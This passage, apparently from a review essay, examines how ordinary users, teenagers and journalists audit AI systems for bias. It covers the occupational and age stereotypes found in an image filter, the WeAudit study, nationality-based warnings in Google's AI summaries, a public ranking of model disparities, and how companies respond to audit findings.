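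The participants got the idea for the audit while playing with the model. One of them applied the prompt "basketball player" to a photograph of a Black woman and got a picture of a Black man. "Tennis player" turned the same woman white. The group decided to test whether the model reinforced stereotypes about occupations. They chose 25 occupations and put each into four templates, which described the person as tired, happy, at work or with friends. Applying each prompt to 12 photographs made 1,200 tests, which they ran by hand and recorded in a shared spreadsheet. A week earlier, small groups had each run about 30 tests on filters of their own, too few to support firm conclusions.

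The teenagers then analyzed 13 of the occupations, and the researchers separately coded all 1,200 images.

| Occupation and feature | Teenagers' figure | Researchers' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rapper, looks masculine | 96% | 96% |
| Carpenter, looks masculine | 91.7% | 94% |
| Fast food worker, looks feminine | 80% ("at work" prompts) | 75% |
| Nail technician, looks feminine | 87% to 100%, depending on the group | 75% |
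| Priest, looks masculine | 100% | 83% |

The two sets of figures always go in the same direction, but some pairs are closer than others. For priests, they differ by about eight images out of 48. The researchers found appearance hard to judge too. When three of them coded the same images, they agreed only about half the time on whether the model had changed someone's complexion or exaggerated their gender, so they replaced both categories. One of the teenagers had already noticed this problem with age and persuaded her group to count wrinkles and gray hair instead of deciding who looked "older".

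The teenagers' findings about age are also the best evidence that they saw something experts had overlooked. They had set out to study race and gender, but five of their six small groups reported changes in age. The researchers later found that the model had added or removed wrinkles or gray hair in 47 percent of images and changed a person's apparent race in 13 percent. Morales-Navarro and colleagues knew of no earlier bias audit of images that had examined age. Age is an ordinary category in audits of text, however. LangBiTe's libraries cover it, and Mahajan varied it in the audit of financial advice.

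The design had no neutral prompt, such as "a person at work". Some of the aging may therefore come from the filter itself, or from the word "tired", which appeared in a quarter of the prompts. Comparisons between occupations avoid this problem because every occupation went into the same four templates. All the senators had wrinkles, for example, while the model removed wrinkles from 17 percent of the STEM students.

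The teenagers also had a lot of help. Researchers supplied the photographs, built the spreadsheet, combined the group's ideas into a single hypothesis and encouraged participants to count what they saw. The workshops took 28 hours over two weeks. The study shows that teenagers can do most of an audit with help from trained people, which is encouraging for schools and community groups, but it doesn't show what they could do alone.

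### Students and Stable Diffusion

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website to help ordinary users find and report bias. It shows the images from two prompts side by side, offers examples of biases that experts have found, and has a form for reports. In the main study, 45 students at an American university spent 40 minutes using it to test Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They could then discuss one another's findings for three weeks. They submitted 164 reports, and 17 of the students posted comments.

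Seeing two sets of images together helped auditors notice problems. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they compared them with the pictures for "Indian people", which had much better quality. About three-quarters of the reports compared two prompts. A tool that shows a matched pair would probably help people who have never heard of one.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the students surfaced previously undetected biases, but the evidence is weak. No group of experts tested the same model for comparison, and 69 percent of the tags that named an affected group were for race or gender, which experts already study most. Students who viewed more of the expert examples reported more harms per prompt they tried (r = 0.77). The examples may have helped, or keener students may have done more of everything. Some students copied the examples closely. One submitted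 a report on "professional" and "unprofessional" headshots immediately after viewing an example about hairstyles.

The choice of participants may explain why the topics were so familiar. The researchers recruited students to avoid burdening marginalized communities with an early version of the system, so the study hardly tests whether people with unusual experiences find unusual problems.

Deng and colleagues also had 84 paid online workers check the reports. On average, about 80 percent of the workers could understand why the reporter considered an output harmful. In a few cases, everyone on the research team understood the harm but most of the workers did not. The researchers suspect that these reports came from members of groups that few of the workers belonged to. If that is right, a company that accepts only reports confirmed by a majority would discard some of the findings it most needs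 from ordinary users.

### What carries over to text?

The teenagers' audit and WeAudit both concern images, which are much easier to compare than text. Anyone can see at a glance that a filter has turned a woman into a man, but reading 1,200 chatbot answers as long as those in the health test by Pu and colleagues would take about 21 hours at 250 words a minute. Deng and colleagues expect people who audit text to need extra support.

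Some gaps in text also can't be detected from a single pair of answers. In the salary audit, GPT-4o rounded its answers to steps much larger than its average gap between "he" and "she", so a person comparing two replies would usually have seen either no difference or one far larger than the average.

Choosing what to test should carry over better to text audits. The teenagers thought of rappers and nail technicians, which Morales-Navarro and colleagues had not seen in earlier expert audits. One suggested nurses because his mother and all her friends were nurses and Black women. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), a participant tested an AI system for misconceptions about Africa that she had learned about in a class on world cultures. Tenants and patients could also draw on what they know to suggest tests. They could notice differences such as a refusal or a warning that appears for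 only one group, since seeing these doesn't require averaging results.

### Alone with an Italian, alone with an Algerian

In August 2026, the French humorist Alicia C'est Tout found such a difference in Google's AI summaries, which appear above search results. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026), an article on the French news site Next, describes her video. She first typed "je suis seule avec un italien" ("I am alone with an Italian man", with "alone" in the feminine form). The summary's advice was to enjoy the Italian charm but trust her intuition if she didn't feel safe. When she changed "italien" to "algérien", the summary's second sentence gave instructions for calling or texting the emergency services if she felt in danger.

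Her two searches are a single matched pair, which can't establish a pattern. Saliou therefore ran an extended version of the test on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. All three seemed, to varying degrees, to favor the Western nationalities she tried and disfavor several African ones. All three also portrayed "gitans", a French term for Roma, as dangerous from the start. Imperatrice (2026) also repeated the test with several models and origins in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, for the technology site Numerama. These chatbot tests support the suspicion that the problem is wider, but they don't directly confirm the humorist's result, because a summary of search results may also depend on which pages the search finds.

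The Italian fact-checking site Facta tested the summaries themselves. Capoccia (2026), in *L’IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, reports searches in Italian for about 45 nationalities on August 26 and 27. When the searches described a woman alone with a Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian or Albanian man, Google displayed the same warning word for word, with phone numbers for the emergency services and a hotline for victims of violence. For other nationalities, it gave responses such as advice to be open or a request for more context. For an Israeli man, it said that nationality does not define a person's character. When the searches described a man alone with a woman, only "Albanian" produced a warning.

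The results depended heavily on the wording and language of the search. Users searching in English had received warnings about Indian and Chinese men, but Facta's Italian searches produced none. Other users, who wanted to rebut the accusation of racism, showed that "white person" and "Christian" triggered warnings while "Black person" and "Muslim" did not. Facta got the same results in Italian.

An auditor who varied only race or religion would therefore have reported the opposite bias from one who varied nationality. Tonneau and colleagues found this problem when they signaled the same group in several ways. Google may have trained its system to be more careful about "Black" and "Muslim" than about "Algerian", though that wouldn't explain the warnings about white people and Christians.

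The results give little support to the idea that the summaries reflect real differences in risk. The summaries treat a Christian as more dangerous than a Buddhist, and Chinese men as dangerous only in English. Telling a woman how to get help can be reasonable when she says she is alone with a man, but the advice shouldn't depend on where he comes from.

The case only partly fits the claim that users notice what experts miss. Saliou points out that computer scientists know this kind of bias well. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) connects the episode to StereoTales, in which all 23 models tested, including Google's, reproduced harmful associations across ten languages. The humorist contributed by finding a striking example in a widely used product and presenting it so that anyone could check it in a minute.

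The journalists judged the answers themselves, which is good enough when one answer recommends coffee and another recommends calling the police. Smaller differences need written criteria and more than one reader, as in the election audit by de la Fuente and colleagues.

### Which biases does the public want investigated?

Alexander and colleagues instead used a model to find 506 disparities, then asked members of the public to choose which ones deserved attention. The scenarios came from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies Americans' daily activities, such as shopping and childcare. GPT-5.4 played characters of different races, genders and political views, each of whom chose between two actions. In one scenario, 25 percent of very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character with other political views did. The audit therefore tests how a model portrays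 different groups, which may not match how it treats users who belong to them.

The researchers reran 306 of the cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups' choices fell in the same relative order more than 92 percent of the time. This makes it less likely that most of the disparities were due to chance. But the reruns used the same invented people, so a quirk in one set of 20 could have produced the same disparity in every model.

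Then 500 American adults compared these 306 cases in pairs, making 8,010 choices about which case more urgently needed a review for bias. When different participants judged the same pair, they agreed only 52.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin flips. A typical split of 62 to 38 would produce about that much agreement. Participants still shared some priorities. When all the choices were combined, 36 cases ranked reliably high and 34 reliably low, while randomly shuffled choices produced an average of 17 such cases.

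Participants gave priority to decisions with higher stakes and to cases where every member of a group made the same choice. In their comments, they also mentioned how many people a situation affected. One person chose a case about meals over one about childcare because "not everyone has children, everyone eats". The size of the gap between groups (the demographic parity difference) was related to priority only in cases about politics. The type of activity explained only 6.4 percent of the variation in priority, so an auditor who looked only at hiring and health care would have missed many of the cases people cared about.

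Participants saw only large gaps, because with 20 characters in each group, a gap had to be large to reach statistical significance. The researchers also told them that every gap was significant. Their responses therefore don't show that the public is indifferent to the size of a gap.

Some participants accepted disparities because they matched their own stereotypes. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male characters to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women seem scared, while another thought it "definitely fits". Eight people cited a stereotype to defend a disparity (13 comments), and seven rejected a disparity because it contradicted a stereotype (nine comments). Together, these made up about 5 percent of the 451 comments analyzed, so most participants didn't openly reason this way.

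The rankings may still reflect such beliefs. Cases about gender received the lowest priority, even when the model portrayed a whole group as identical. In one case, ranked 276th out of 306, every non-binary character chose to make their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. One participant found that behavior "believable". A public panel can draw attention to cases that researchers would dismiss as trivial, but a low ranking is poor evidence that a disparity is harmless. Alexander and colleagues recommend including people from the groups concerned and recording disagreements alongside the rankings.

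### What happens to the findings?

Companies' responses don't closely follow the quality of the evidence. The first four cases in this table come from Shen and colleagues.

| Case | Evidence | Publicity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter previews cropped out Black people | Many tests by users | Extensive | Twitter promised to rely less on the algorithm and give users more control |
| Twitter previews cropped out women's heads | A few examples | Little | Little effect |
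| Yelp allegedly hid good reviews of businesses that didn't advertise | Never proven | Extensive | Lawsuits, all unsuccessful |
| Booking.com turned the lowest ratings into 2.5 out of 10 | A researcher confirmed it | Little | The company later lowered the minimum to 1 |
| Google's summaries warned about some nationalities | Two searches, then tests by several newsrooms | Extensive | Google promised corrections, but some warnings remained |

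Publicity seems to help, and getting it depends partly on whether users can talk to each other. Twitter users built on one another's tests in public, and business owners compared notes on Yelp's forums. Booking.com customers had no place to do this, so they described the problem in their hotel reviews. But these are a few well-known cases, and Booking.com eventually made a change without much public pressure.

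The date of Google's response is unclear. Le Fil IA's *Gemini est-elle raciste… ou simplement moins hypocrite que nous ?* (2026), which AI agents wrote and published without human review, says Google acknowledged the problem on August 20 and the same searches gave neutral answers a few days later. But Saliou dates the humorist's discovery to August 23, so either one of the dates is wrong or Google was responding to earlier complaints, which Capoccia traces to mid-August.

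Facta still found warnings on August 26 and 27, after Google said it had solved the problem. A correction may work for the searches in a viral video but not for other languages or nationalities, so auditors should save their prompts and run the whole set again, including the versions nobody complained about.

Deng and colleagues interviewed ten people who evaluate generative AI for a living, mostly at large American companies, and showed them the students' reports. The evaluators wanted to know what the user had seen, why it was harmful and whom it harmed. Some also wanted a rating of how serious the harm was. One said that a report deserved more weight if the reporter belonged to the affected group, which users could indicate with a checkbox on the form.

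Several developers said they would give priority to reports that surprised other users. One explained that surprise helped identify problems that might attract media attention. Deng and colleagues criticize this reasoning because it puts the company's reputation ahead of the people harmed. Favoring surprising reports could also disadvantage people who report a well-known bias. The developers found the reports useful, but none of the reports concerned their own products, so the interviews don't show whether they would fix the problems.

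### Are volunteers working for free?

Students in the WeAudit study tried about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, so much of their work did not appear in the reports. Some who submitted few reports made observations that developers considered especially valuable. Paying only for reports would undervalue these students, but one developer pointed out that paying for time might reward others for pretending to search.

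Paying people to search is cheap enough that cost is not a convincing reason to avoid it. The students' 40-minute sessions add up to 30 hours. At about $19 an hour, the rate Alexander and colleagues paid their participants, 164 reports would have cost $570, or about $3.50 each. A company would also have to pay to recruit suitable people, check their reports and protect them from disturbing material.

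The humorist made a video for the public rather than for a company, and one of the teenagers wanted to warn other young people who might wonder why a filter had changed their faces. Other volunteers want companies to act. Participants in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* thought reports should go to the AI's developers or a "higher-up CEO", but they also had concerns about how people would use their contributions.

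Payment wouldn't resolve that concern, because the company would still decide which problems to fix. Deng and colleagues suggest that users should also be able to organize independently of the companies they audit. They want governments to create a "safe harbor", a legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems. This would matter most to people like the freelance reporter who depends on a single account.
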